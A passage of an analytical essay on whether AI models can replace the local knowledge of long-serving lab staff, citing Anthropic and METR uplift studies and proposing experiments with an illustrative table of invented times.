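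Anthropic reports that staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than a year ago, even on the most complex tasks. This suggests that models need less local knowledge from corrections. But staff may have written some of that knowledge into better prompts and project guides as they learned what the models tend to get wrong. These would still help a frozen model, since a guide has to be written only once, but the knowledge would have come from experienced people.

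One Anthropic study came close to measuring a model's judgement separately from a researcher's. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked them for the next step. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

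The model also had everything the researcher had typed up to that point, including any local facts. The study therefore tests whether a model can continue an investigation that an insider has set up. A fresh model with the same files but none of the researcher's messages might do nearly as well or much worse, and Anthropic could test this using the same sessions.

Delegating work to models may also reduce how much local knowledge staff gain. One Anthropic employee said that some days everything works well, but on days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. One of Owen's interviewees had worried about this in 2024, before agents wrote much of anyone's code. If insiders learn less about their own systems, they will have less to put in prompts. The present speed-up may partly depend on experience people gained when they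 did the work by hand.

### Comparing long-serving staff with new hires

Researchers could adapt the comparison proposed earlier for debugging by giving long-serving staff and equally skilled new hires the same models. A comparison without AI would be hard to arrange. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that many developers no longer agree to work without AI.

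METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task, so people can't inflate the result by switching to work that AI makes quick. In a pilot, METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

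A laboratory could use the same design with two groups of people and problems from its own codebase. With invented times for one problem, the results might look like this:

| Long-serving staff, older model | New hires, older model | Long-serving staff, newer model | New hires, newer model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 20 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours | The newer model finds the local knowledge in the files |
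| 10 hours | 20 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours | The newer model helps both groups, and local knowledge matters as much as before |
| 10 hours | 20 hours | 5 hours | 18 hours | The newer model helps mainly people who know what to tell it |

The lab should also score the quality of the work, because a new hire may accept a wrong answer quickly. If a gap remained, the rest of the three-part test would show whether documents or months on the job close it.

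A test using existing records would take less work. The laboratory could take tasks that agents have finished, remove anything only an insider would know from the prompts and corrections, and run the same model again with the same files. Because results vary between attempts, it could compare these runs with new runs that use the full prompts. If the model mostly succeeded either way, the insiders' remarks had saved it time at most. If it failed without them, the laboratory would have a list of the facts the model needed and could check how many were already written down.
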